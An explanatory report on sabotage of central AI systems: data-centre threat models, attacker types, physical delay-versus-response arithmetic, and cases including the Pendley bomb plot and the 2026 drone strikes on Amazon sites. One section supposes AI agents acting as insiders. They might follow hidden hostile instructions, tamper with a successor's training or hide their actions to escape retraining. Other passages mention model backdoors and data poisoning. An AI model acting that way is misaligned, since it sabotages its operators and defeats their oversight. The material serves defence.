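# Sabotage of central AI systems: threats and defences

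## What counts as an attack on a central AI system, and who might attempt one

A central AI system is an AI model that many other services or decisions depend on, together with the computers, staff, power and networks that run it. Sabotage of such a system is deliberate, unauthorised action to stop, destroy or degrade it. The subject lies between information security and infrastructure protection. Most of its methods are older than modern AI, since banks, telephone companies and power stations have long had to plan for arson, dishonest administrators and hostile states. Dependence on AI is more recent. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank study of American data centres, counts more than 440 uses of AI in the US public sector whose outputs are the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security.

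How central a system is depends on what would happen without it. A hospital whose staff can return to telephones and paper within ten minutes relies on its triage model much less than one whose staff have forgotten the paper procedure, even if both use the same model. The most central AI systems overlap with critical infrastructure. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, defines critical infrastructure as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, the economy, national security or essential services.

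"Assassinating" an AI system is a figure of speech. Unlike a person, a model exists as files, and the operator can start it again on other machines if one intact copy survives. Security practitioners call the act sabotage.

### The layers of the system

The model itself consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. They are stored as files, alongside checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and training state used to resume an interrupted run. Training computers produce the weights, and serving computers load them to answer requests.

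*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides this machinery into four zones. The computing zone holds the specialised chips, called accelerators, and the fast networks between them. The storage zone holds data and models, and the access zone receives requests from outside. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, manage accounts and keep logs. That zone contains most of the control plane, which is the software and accounts through which administrators create, change and delete everything else. The control plane also includes the small controller on each server's motherboard that can restart the machine without help from its operating system.

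Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power, cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a companion project. A defender still has to include them, because cutting a model's electricity stops it just as deleting its weights does. The American Security Project estimates that cooling a medium-sized data centre takes about 110 million gallons of water a year, and the utilities that supply water and power answer to different regulators from the data centre. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank New America, instead uses six layers, from hardware to geopolitics. The choice of scheme matters little as long as it covers every part of the system.

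Damage spreads further from some layers than from others. A failed cooling plant stops one building, and a network fault can cut off a building that is otherwise working. Losing staff does damage more slowly, because the machines keep running until something breaks that only an absent engineer knows how to repair. But someone with a powerful account in the control plane may be able to reach the weights, servers and backups at every site within a few minutes.

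### What an attack can do

Information security has three aims: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and code stay unaltered) and availability (the system works when needed). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an AI example of each. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality, though the service keeps running as before. Someone who plants a backdoor that makes a coding model write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears breaches integrity. An attack on availability can be as simple as a flood of requests, and Guo and Tomlinson add that an attacker can craft each request to use an unusual amount of computation. Sabotage directly concerns integrity and availability, but confidentiality also matters because stolen passwords and site plans make sabotage much easier.

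Banerjee and Aarne consider availability well protected because companies lose revenue and customers during outages. This argument is good for ordinary faults but weaker for sabotage. When an ambulance dispatch model fails, the operator loses its fees, but the ambulance service and its patients lose much more, so the operator has reason to buy less protection than they would want. The American Security Project finds that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so an operator under attack has few other machines to move to.

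An attack on a central AI system can have four outcomes, which call for different preparations. In a temporary outage, nothing is lost, and service returns when the power, network link or locked account is restored. If data or weights are permanently lost, the machines still work but have nothing to run. Destruction of hardware leaves the operator with nowhere to run the files, even though they survive elsewhere. In hidden degradation, the system keeps answering but performs worse. The Sandia National Laboratories paper *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attackers who would rather slow an AI system, flood its users with false alarms or lower its accuracy than take it over.

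Researchers disagree about how hard the last of these is to notice. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which lowers a model's abilities, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker, and they think benchmarks and performance monitoring can catch sabotage fairly easily. If someone adds random noise to the weights, the model's error jumps well above the errors logged at earlier checkpoints. Small damage may be harder to detect than such a large, sudden change, because a slight deliberate decline could be mistaken for the effect of ordinary hardware faults. Guo and Tomlinson report that some defective chips return wrong arithmetic without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption, and that hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly.

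Losing every copy of a model's weights is more serious than losing a building. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes the weights of a leading model as the product of hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labour, yet only terabytes in size. A two-terabyte file crosses a ten-gigabit line in about 27 minutes. An operator who has sent a copy elsewhere and then loses the building faces a large bill and perhaps months of waiting for new hardware, but can restore the same model.

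If the attacker instead leaves the building intact but destroys every copy of the model, the operator must train again. For a large model this takes weeks or months, and it requires the original data and code, which the same attacker may have deleted. The new model will also differ from the old one because training is not deterministic, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, so every service that had tested the old model has to test the new one. Keeping an extra copy out of the attacker's reach avoids all this and costs little, but that copy could also be stolen. Encrypting it reduces this risk, though the operator must then avoid leaking or losing the key.

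### Who might attack

Concern about attacks on data centres is growing, but evidence is limited. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data-centre operators. In a survey that the American Security Project cites, 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. But data centres have no general duty to report intrusions, and the same study notes that the scale of the problem is hard to know. Any ranking of attackers therefore relies on judgement rather than incident counts. RAND's five Security Levels rank protection by the attacker's ability, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, but a defender also has to consider what the attacker wants.

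States have the widest range of means. Banerjee and Aarne credit them with large budgets, undisclosed software flaws and teams that can sustain an operation against a well-defended target. They get in through networks, suppliers or recruited employees, and they aim to gain a military advantage or slow a rival. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes both direct physical action and indirect methods, such as contaminating a rival's training data. States may also break in years before they do any damage. According to the American Security Project, the US cybersecurity agency reported in February 2024 that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years.

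Diplomatic consequences and fear of retaliation deter states, but only if the victim can tell who did it. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to tamper with AI models until AI became more important to weapons or a race between the United States and China grew urgent. Open war removes much of the restraint on attacking buildings, as Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026 showed.

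An insider, someone who misuses access that the organisation gave them, needs far less money. The motive may be ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign service, and the means are a valid account and knowledge of which alarms go unchecked. The American Security Project notes that industry surveys find five times as many breaches by insiders as by outsiders, though that figure covers breaches in general rather than sabotage. In a recent case involving alleged spying for secrets, federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Prosecution deters many insiders because their employer knows who they are. Banerjee and Aarne think it deters executives less, because senior people can override security controls and explain unusual access as business.

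Ideological groups and lone individuals usually have little money and no account on the system, so their remaining options are crude physical attacks or poisoning public data. Authorities allege that in April 2026 a 20-year-old Texan threw a petrol bomb at the gate of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters, smashed glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* takes these details from the criminal complaint and adds that PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, both critical of AI development, condemned the violence. The case had not gone to trial by 8 July, when a judge set the date of the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Guards, fences and protection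 for staff away from work can still help against attackers who expect to be caught, whom the threat of prison does little to deter.

Opposition to AI is not a sign of an attack. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* describes leaked police and intelligence documents that appear to group ideologies, ordinary complaints and online trolling together. Sledge and Biddle (2026) report in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* that police scan social media for posts against AI data centres. Civil-liberties lawyers object that this treats strong opinions as a first step to violence. According to Tom's Hardware, seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre near their homes. Such opposition is too common to identify the few who would attack, and threats and trespass are more useful warning signs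 for defenders.

Banerjee and Aarne rank criminals low as a threat because tampering with a model is difficult and earns little compared with ransomware or theft. They mention one exception, a criminal who biases the models that investors use and trades ahead of them, but judge the scheme too uncertain to be worth the effort. Their argument covers only attacks on integrity. Ransomware is an attack on availability, and an operator whose customers cannot wait is an attractive victim. Police have trouble reaching gangs abroad, so a working backup may be the better deterrent, because it gives the operator little reason to pay.

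AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own with tools and accounts, are the newest potential attackers, and Guo and Tomlinson already count them as insiders. An agent can attack a system without holding a grudge, because it may pursue a goal that its developers never meant to train into it or follow hostile instructions hidden in a document it reads. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular that a misaligned agent with access to training systems could tamper with the training of its successor. They list retraining, modification and decommissioning as consequences for an agent that is caught, but nobody can say with confidence that these prospects deter it, and they might equally give it a reason to hide what it does. Limits on an agent's access do not depend on whether it can be deterred.

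### When a stop is not an attack

A shutdown is authorised if the operator's rules or the law entitle the people who order it to do so. Without that authority it is sabotage, even if the motive is good. An engineer who deletes files an hour after being dismissed commits sabotage, even if she types the same command she would have used to carry out a board decision. An engineer who switches off a model because she believes it is dangerous may be right about the danger, but she has still committed sabotage if neither the rules nor the law allowed her to stop it. This is one reason to write such rules before anyone needs them.

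Authority over an AI system is often split. A company may rent machines from a data-centre operator to run a model that belongs to a third party. Guo and Tomlinson describe this as a three-way "trust dilemma", because each party has something to fear from the other two. The operator's contract may allow it to cut the power when bills go unpaid, but that gives it no right to alter the model's weights. A government can order a system shut down on its own territory under its own law, but if its hackers stop a server abroad, their orders carry no authority in that country.

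Computers cannot settle such questions because they check whether a user has permission, not whether the user is entitled to it. A thief with an administrator's password has all the administrator's permissions. Thapa and colleagues use the term "control authority" for who or what decides outcomes once a system is compromised, whether people, the AI or the adversary. Defenders therefore have to make an impostor's stop command fail and a rightful one succeed quickly, and each goal makes the other harder.

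### Building a threat model

A threat model describes what an operator protects, who might attack it, by what routes and at what cost to the operator. The analyst starts with an asset and looks for an attacker who has both a reason and a way to harm it. The analyst then identifies the attacker's route, the warning signs that would appear along it before the damage is done, and a control that blocks the attack or limits the harm. A named person should accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it.

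A hypothetical operator runs a model that ranks emergency calls for ambulance services. Its East site has 1,000 accelerators, which train new versions of the model and serve requests. Its West site has 600, which only serve requests. Serving requests in the busiest hour takes 800 accelerators. One control plane runs both sites.

Recovery time is how long a service can be down before the harm is unacceptable. Here it is thirty minutes, because dispatchers can rank calls by hand for that long. Recovery point is how much recent data the operator can accept losing, which this operator sets at eight hours for training. East sends a checkpoint to a backup at West every six hours, and each transfer takes forty minutes. If East fails just before a transfer finishes, the newest complete copy is six hours and forty minutes old, which is within the limit. With a checkpoint every eight hours, that copy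 could be eight hours and forty minutes old, which would exceed it.

| Asset | Attacker | Route | Warning signs | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights | Aggrieved administrator | Deletion at both sites through the shared control plane | Changed backup settings; bulk deletion requests | Backup at West that nobody can alter for 12 months; two approvers for deletions | Up to 6 h 40 min of training lost |
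| East site | State at war | Physical destruction | Official warnings; strikes on similar sites | West takes over all serving | A quarter of peak demand unmet; no training until new hardware arrives |
| Accuracy of the rankings | State, through a data supplier | False examples in training data | Falling scores on a fixed set of past calls | Records of where data came from; tests on every checkpoint | A decline too small for the tests to show |
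| Service at the busiest hour | Criminals who want a ransom | Flood of costly requests | Sudden rise in computation per request | Limits for each customer; reserved capacity for dispatchers | Slower answers for other customers |

The table's second row shows that West can take over within the thirty minutes, since it already serves the model, but that its 600 accelerators can handle only three quarters of demand in the busiest hour. The operator should decide in advance whether to buy 200 more or agree with the ambulance services which calls dispatchers will rank by hand.

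The trouble in the first row begins with an account that can do everything. Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. For example, a training job may write new checkpoints but not delete old ones, a serving machine may read the weights but not change them, and an agent that tidies log files has no access to backups. The rule takes time to follow, because people have to ask for access they used to have. Banerjee and Aarne say that security measures in general slow work down and that developers resist them for that reason.

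Layered defence puts several controls in an attacker's way, so that no single failure is enough. How much protection this adds depends on whether the controls fail independently. If an attack must pass three controls that each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If one stolen password switches off all three, and attackers get that password one time in ten, it succeeds once in ten. Neither number is a forecast, because real attackers don't act at random. But because a shared password can remove so much protection, this operator's backup needs its own accounts, outside the shared control plane.

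Recovering from a backup is harder for the attack in the accuracy row. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a fictional developer that discovers after nine months that someone has compromised its coding model. An operator that kept only thirty days of checkpoints would have no clean copy by then. The operator here keeps twelve months of checkpoints, so it could restore a version from before the tampering, but it would lose nine months of training instead of the eight hours it had planned for.

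## The 2021 plot to bomb an Amazon data centre

In early 2021, Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old from Wichita Falls in Texas, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, northern Virginia. He is an example of an attacker who has no account on the system he wants to harm. The FBI arrested him after he loaded what he thought were bombs into his car. The court papers describe three months of preparation, almost all of it far from the site.

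### From a forum post to an arrest

On 8 January 2021 a member of the public told the FBI about posts on MyMilitia.com, a forum for organising militia groups. A user called Dionysus had written that he planned a dangerous "little experiment", and when someone asked what outcome he wanted, he answered "death". According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Charged With Intent to Attack Data Centers*, a confidential source then gave the FBI the user's email address, which led agents to Pendley.

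In late January Pendley began exchanging encrypted messages with a second source, unaware that this person was reporting to the FBI. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers* says he later admitted telling the source of his plan that month and sending a list of data-centre addresses in late February. He also admitted that he eagerly accepted the source's offer to help him get plastic explosive, then showed the source a hand-drawn map of one data centre with routes in and out. Washingtonian's *Texas Man Planned to Blow Up a Data Center in Virginia* (2021) adds that he ordered a map of Virginia and painted his silver car black with a coating he could peel off after the attack.

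On 31 March the source introduced Pendley to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. The two met again on 8 April in Fort Worth, where the employee gave Pendley inert devices and showed him how to arm them. Agents watching the handover arrested him once the devices were in his car. At his home they found masks, wigs, notes and flashcards about the attack. He pleaded guilty in June to a malicious attempt to destroy a building with an explosive, which carries five to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers* records that a judge sentenced him to 10 years in October.

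Pendley believed that the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used the servers. The Dallas Observer's *Feds* reports that he hoped the government would overreact to the bombing and so persuade undecided Americans that they lived under a dictatorship. A dramatic explosion may be enough for an attacker with this aim, even if it doesn't cause a long outage.

The FBI's involvement limits what defenders can learn from the plot. Pendley disclosed his plan before the source offered to help with explosives, so the intention appears to have been his own. But nobody knows whether he could have obtained explosives without that help, or how far he would have got in Virginia.

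### Could one site carry most of the internet?

Pendley told the source that a successful attack could "kill off about 70% of the internet". According to Washingtonian, he had counted 24 buildings in an Amazon complex and thought that together they carried this share. The magazine agrees that an enormous part of the world's data flows through Washington's Virginia suburbs. Local officials have long claimed that 70 per cent of internet traffic passes through Loudoun County, where Ashburn is. Even if that doubtful figure were right, it would cover many companies' buildings across the whole county, not just one Amazon complex.

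His plan also fails by his own figures. If 24 buildings carried 70 per cent of the internet in equal shares, each would carry just under 3 per cent. The Dallas Observer reports that he had at least three data centres in mind, and three would carry less than 9 per cent.

Routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, would also have sent most of that traffic around any broken links, though more slowly if the remaining lines were crowded. Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with their own power and network. A customer who runs copies of a service in two zones can stay online if one building is destroyed. Customers who kept everything in the bombed building would have lost their service, and people working there could have died.

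A software fault can cause wider disruption than an explosion. In October 2025, a fault in the automation behind one Amazon database service in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day without damaging any buildings.

Pendley's belief is closer to the truth for a large AI model in training. The accelerators in one training run constantly exchange results, so operators usually put thousands of them in one building or campus. If the hypothetical ambulance operator lost its East site, for example, it would lose all its training too.

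### The stages of a physical attack

Protective-security guidance commonly divides a planned attack into stages, because at each stage the attacker has to do something that another person might notice. The order of the stages varies, and an impulsive attacker may skip most of them. The table compares the usual signs of each stage with what the authorities reported about Pendley.

| Stage | What a defender might notice | What Pendley did | Who could have seen it |
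|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Threats; unusual interest in a site's address or customers | Posted vague threats; later sent a list of addresses | Forum users saw the threats; the FBI's source saw the list |
| Surveillance | Repeated visits, photographs, questions about guards' shifts | Drew a map with routes in and out | The FBI's source |
| Acquisition | Odd purchases; stolen passes, uniforms or vehicles | Sought explosives; disguised his car | The FBI and its source; perhaps neighbours |
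| Rehearsal | Practice drives; false alarms that test the response | Wrote notes and flashcards | Nobody, until agents searched his home |
| Approach | A vehicle that ignores the gate; a person at the fence | Loaded the car in Texas | The agents who arrested him |

Guards in Ashburn could not have seen any of the signs in the right-hand columns. The Justice Department's accounts mention no visit to the site, and Pendley was more than a thousand miles away when agents stopped him. A site's staff normally have their best chance of noticing an attacker when he comes to study the site, but satellite and street-level images now let people do much of this from home.

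An operator can still prepare for warning signs that appear elsewhere. Its security team needs a named contact in the local police and the FBI, so that if investigators find a list of addresses on a suspect's phone, someone calls every site on the list. Receptionists and contractors need a simple way to report strange questions, and somebody has to compare reports from different sites. One man photographing a gate means little, but seeing the same car outside three of a company's data centres in a week is worth reporting to the police.

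### Delay must outlast the response

If an attacker reaches the site unnoticed, its physical defences have to detect him, slow him down and summon someone who can stop him. The outermost defence is stand-off distance, the space between the building and the nearest point a vehicle can reach. Blast weakens quickly with distance, so open ground can protect a wall better than thicker concrete would. A fence delays a person on foot only briefly, but anyone who climbs it is unlikely to have entered by mistake. Vehicle barriers, such as bollards and rising steel plates, stop cars and lorries that could drive through a fence.

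Guards check visitors and assess alarms, but unarmed guards may have to leave an armed intruder to the police. An entry vestibule, a small room whose two doors never open at the same time, prevents a stranger from following an employee straight inside. Cameras show a guard what set off an alarm, but they are less useful for raising one because people soon stop noticing much on a wall of quiet screens. Intrusion sensors on fences, doors and walls raise alarms without anyone watching.

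For these measures to work together, the barriers still ahead of the intruder when the alarm sounds must delay him for longer than it takes a guard to check the alarm and responders to reach him. If *D* is the delay, *C* the checking time and *T* the response time, the site needs *D* > *C* + *T*.

An intruder on foot would need twelve minutes to reach the accelerators at the ambulance operator's East site: one to cross the fence, one for the yard, three for the outer door, three for the vestibule and four for the door of the server hall. A guard takes two minutes to check an alarm, and the police need seven more to reach the intruder.

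| Where the alarm sounds, and who responds | Delay left | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer door, once it gives way; police | 7 min | 2 + 7 = 9 min | Police 2 min late |
| Fence, as he starts to climb; police | 12 min | 2 + 7 = 9 min | Police 3 min early |
| Fence, but the guard takes 6 min to check; police | 12 min | 6 + 7 = 13 min | Police 1 min late |
| Outer door, once it gives way; guards 2 min away | 7 min | 2 + 2 = 4 min | Guards 3 min early |

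Moving the alarm from the door to the fence makes the defence succeed without any change to the walls or the police. A second fence would not have helped in the first row, because the intruder would have crossed it before anybody knew he was there. The third row shows the effect of false alarms. If foxes and wind set off the fence sensor every night, guards start to respond more slowly, and the extra four minutes use up the whole margin. A careful operator would therefore time real drills, at night and in bad weather, instead of relying on a supplier's figures.

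An attacker with a vehicle bomb has finished his task once the vehicle is close enough, so doors inside the building add nothing to *D*. Defenders have to detect the attack before the vehicle reaches the barrier, or much earlier, as happened with Pendley. Fences and bollards don't slow drones like those that hit Amazon and Yandex data centres in 2026, and an insider with a valid pass meets almost no delay. The draft Security Level 5 standard covers how to build rooms to resist more capable attackers.

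### Attacks on staff

The homes of people who run AI systems have far less protection than data centres. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's affidavit, alleges that the accused threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, burning the top of a driveway gate, and arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5:00. Security staff there reported him saying that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him with incendiary devices, kerosene and a lighter.

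Nobody was injured. He also carried an anti-AI document that listed names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The Justice Department alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman.

ABC7 San Francisco reports that he has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and that his lawyer told the press he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. His preliminary hearing was due on 19 August. Police records show that he first checked into a San Francisco hotel four days before the attack (Maxwell 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence of an accomplice, but it gave investigators a reason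 to ask whether he had acted alone.

The delay rule helps little at a house, because someone can throw a bottle from the street in seconds. In this case, the gate and the space behind it kept the fire away from the people inside. An employer can add protection by paying for cameras and stronger gates, keeping home addresses out of public records where the law allows, and telling local police which households have received threats.

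A company can also treat an attack on one place as a warning for the others. According to the complaint, about 80 minutes passed between the fire and the man's arrival at headquarters, although Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026) puts the gap at less than an hour. Either is enough time to alert the guards at the headquarters, three miles away, and lock its doors. The list of names also gives police a reason to warn other companies.

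Losing the only engineer who can restore the backups would probably harm the service more than the death of a chief executive. At least two people should therefore be able to perform each essential task, and they should not always travel together. Threats alone can also harm the service, because a threatened employee may resign.

### Fire at a Starlink station in Poland

Some equipment that an AI service needs is outside its operator's own sites. On 23 September 2026 arsonists attacked a ground station in Poland that connects the satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, to the rest of the internet. Turkish police arrested 85 people over the fire in October, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. Arrests on this scale, in a different country from the fire, suggest that the authorities suspect an organised group. They do not establish who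 ordered the attack, why they did so, or whether the people arrested are guilty.

Communications companies often leave small sites unstaffed, and the barriers at these sites may not delay intruders until police arrive. If the police need 25 minutes and the fence and door together hold for five, a better sensor will mostly improve the recording of the fire, because the police will still arrive too late to prevent it. The money may be better spent on a second connection by a different route. An AI operator that depends on someone else's station cannot guard it, but it can test whether its service survives without that link.

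### Protest, trespass and sabotage

In November 2026 Amsterdam police arrested between 150 and 200 people at a Microsoft data-centre construction site on suspicion of trespass. They were protesting against the use of fossil-fuel generators to power data centres, and the coalition behind the protest demands a halt to the expansion of AI data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* bases its account on a police Facebook post. Officers first seized tools for breaking into the site and let the protesters demonstrate peacefully. Some protesters then forced their way in. Police reported damage and found items allegedly from the site among the protesters' belongings.

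These acts differ in law and in what they mean for a defender. Standing outside with a banner is protest, entering without permission is trespass even if the person only sits down, and taking equipment is theft. Sabotage requires an attempt to harm the system itself, so most of those arrested could be trespassers even if a few had committed sabotage. The site was also still under construction, so damage there may delay future computing capacity but interrupts no existing service. If protesters occupied a working data centre and cut its power, that would be sabotage even if they behaved peacefully.

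The police took the tools and let the march continue, acting on what people carried rather than what they believed. American authorities have sometimes been less careful about this distinction. Cook's *Can “vaguely defined suspicious activity” get you labeled as a terrorist* describes a report by the Department of Homeland Security and a Virginia intelligence centre that names anti-government extremists as a growing threat to data centres. Cook worries that a September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, together with the new label "anti-tech extremism", will encourage police to accuse people.

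Looking for attackers among critics is also inefficient. Suppose that 100,000 people post angry messages about data centres and five of them are planning an attack. A program that finds four of the five and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others would give the police a list of four attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. If each name took one working day to check, one investigator would need about four years to finish the list.

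The greater harm may be that fewer people report threats. The FBI learned of Pendley because someone who saw his posts reported them. Critics of AI are well placed to notice when an acquaintance starts talking about violence, but they are less likely to call the police if they expect to become suspects themselves.

Defenders of wider monitoring can also cite this case, because Pendley's first posts named no data centre and a rule requiring a specific threat to a specific site would have missed him. But he had announced a dangerous act and said he wanted death, which is reason enough to investigate one person whatever his politics. Police could act on that tip without collecting the names of everyone who dislikes Amazon.

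## Drone strikes on Amazon and Yandex data centres in 2026

In 2026 two armies attacked data centres, as Pendley had only planned to do. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in March, and Ukrainian drones damaged three belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading search company, in October. Both companies kept services at several sites so that an accident at one would not stop the rest, but the drones hit more sites than that arrangement could cope with.

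### From impact to water damage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computers and storage to other organisations. The first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. In its public incident log, AWS (2026) first attributed the problem to a "localized power issue". Five hours after the impact, it added that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire. AWS first mentioned drones in the log almost 36 hours after the impact. According to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), that was also the first time Amazon described two UAE facilities as "directly struck".

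The fire brigade switched off both the mains supply and the generators while it fought the fire, so the generators could not provide backup power. Amazon then had to wait for permission to restore the power. Firefighting also caused water damage in some of the facilities, which could ruin servers that had survived the impact and the flames.

An operator can prepare for this sequence. Fire walls and drains keep smoke and water out of neighbouring halls. If each hall has its own power supply, the fire brigade may be able to isolate one and leave the others running. The operator can also walk through the building with the local brigade beforehand and agree on who can allow a restart.

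The second UAE site failed the next morning. Amazon's first reports of the two failures came 17 hours apart, according to IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a timestamped copy of Amazon's messages. In Bahrain, a drone struck close to a third facility and damaged it. Amazon began investigating there three minutes before it reported the second UAE failure. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes outages at three large UAE banks and at Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app. AWS's list of disrupted services includes SageMaker, its platform for training and running AI models.

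### What availability zones can survive

Every AWS region has at least three availability zones with separate power and networks. The zones are "a meaningful distance" apart, but all within 100 kilometres of each other, according to Fortune (2026).

The 100-kilometre limit is a compromise between safety and speed. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message between zones 100 kilometres apart and its reply take at least one millisecond. A bank's database can wait that long for a second zone to confirm each payment. Over the roughly 5,000 kilometres between the Gulf and western Europe, the same exchange takes at least 50 milliseconds, and a program that makes twenty in a row waits at least a second. Customers therefore tend to keep identical copies of their data close together and update distant copies less often. If they lose the whole region, they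 lose any changes made since the distant copy was last updated.

Zones worked as intended on the first night. AWS's main storage service ran normally, and AWS said that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. But Amazon had designed the storage service to survive the total loss of only one zone. After a second zone failed, the service's error rates rose sharply, and nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region. The web page and command-line tool that customers use to manage their machines also failed, so the customers who most needed to move their applications out of the region had trouble doing so.

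A healthy third zone often cannot carry on alone, because many databases keep three copies and accept a change only when a majority agrees. Without this rule, two halves of a broken network could each sell the last seat on the same flight. The database can still accept changes after losing one copy, but it stops after losing two, because the other copies may still be running but out of contact. MongoDB, a database company many of whose customers run on Amazon's machines, suggested in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) adding voting copies in another region to restore a majority.

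Spare capacity also limits how many lost zones a service can survive. If three equal zones each run at 60 per cent of capacity, their combined work would fill 1.8 zones, so two zones can carry all of it but one can carry only 56 per cent. To survive the loss of any two, each zone must normally run at a third of capacity or less, which means paying for at least three times as many machines as the work needs. On the first evening, AWS was already warning that customers moving out of the damaged zone were causing longer waits in the healthy ones.

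### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of being out of action for a long time in a given year. If the zones fail independently, and *p* is the chance for each, the chance of losing two or more is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03 per cent. This would happen once in about 3,400 years.

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several supposedly independent parts at once, such as a war or a fault in software that all the zones share. If such events have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of taking out at least two zones, the total chance of losing at least two rises to 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298, or about 0.53 per cent per year. That is about once in 189 years, and nearly 18 times the chance from independent failures alone.

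If better buildings made every Amazon zone ten times more reliable, with a 0.1 per cent chance of failure each, the total risk would fall only from 0.53 to 0.50 per cent. Keeping a copy in a second region would help much more. If that region also had a 0.53 per cent risk and failed independently, the chance of both regions failing in the same year would be about 0.003 per cent.

These percentages are invented, and too few wars have damaged data centres to estimate the real ones. The example still shows where a defender's money does the most good, and that the choice of second region matters. A UAE company with its backup in Bahrain had followed the usual advice to use two regions, yet the same war damaged both regions within a day. On 2 March AWS recommended moving to other regions, "ideally in Europe".

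The same figures can help estimate the risk customers faced in moving to another zone in the region on 1 March, when only one zone was down. If zones fail independently, the chance that a second also fails is about 1 per cent. With the common cause included, it is about 15 per cent (0.53 divided by 3.46, the percentage chance that at least one zone fails). A customer who knew that a drone had caused the first failure should have put it higher still. Amazon's early messages suggested using the region's other zones, which is sound advice after a power fault, but a second zone failed the next morning and customers who had moved into it had to move again.

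### The data that Amazon could not restore

After the first damage in Bahrain, the region kept running on its remaining zones. Drones disrupted it again on 23 March. Amazon blamed drone activity nearby but did not confirm damage to its buildings, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). MongoDB still listed only one impaired zone on 25 March. By 1 April its databases in Bahrain were not working at all, and customers could not move them elsewhere or restore them from backups held there. Kong, another software company, saw the same decline and told customers on 2 April that it had no date for restoring service, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Amazon dates the disruption of the second Bahrain zone to April.

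Amazon's cloud regions in the UAE and Bahrain were still mostly offline in September. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, lists more than 130 disrupted services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* also reports a later cruise-missile strike on the Bahrain site. Iran, a party to the war, claimed through its state media that the site was destroyed.

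On 15 September Amazon announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had kept only in one of the three zones in the UAE or only in the Bahrain region. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes both notices.

The Bahrain loss is the more worrying of the two because a customer there could have spread copies across several zones, as providers advise, and still have lost them all. A UAE customer with a single copy in a single zone had taken a known risk. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its "regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

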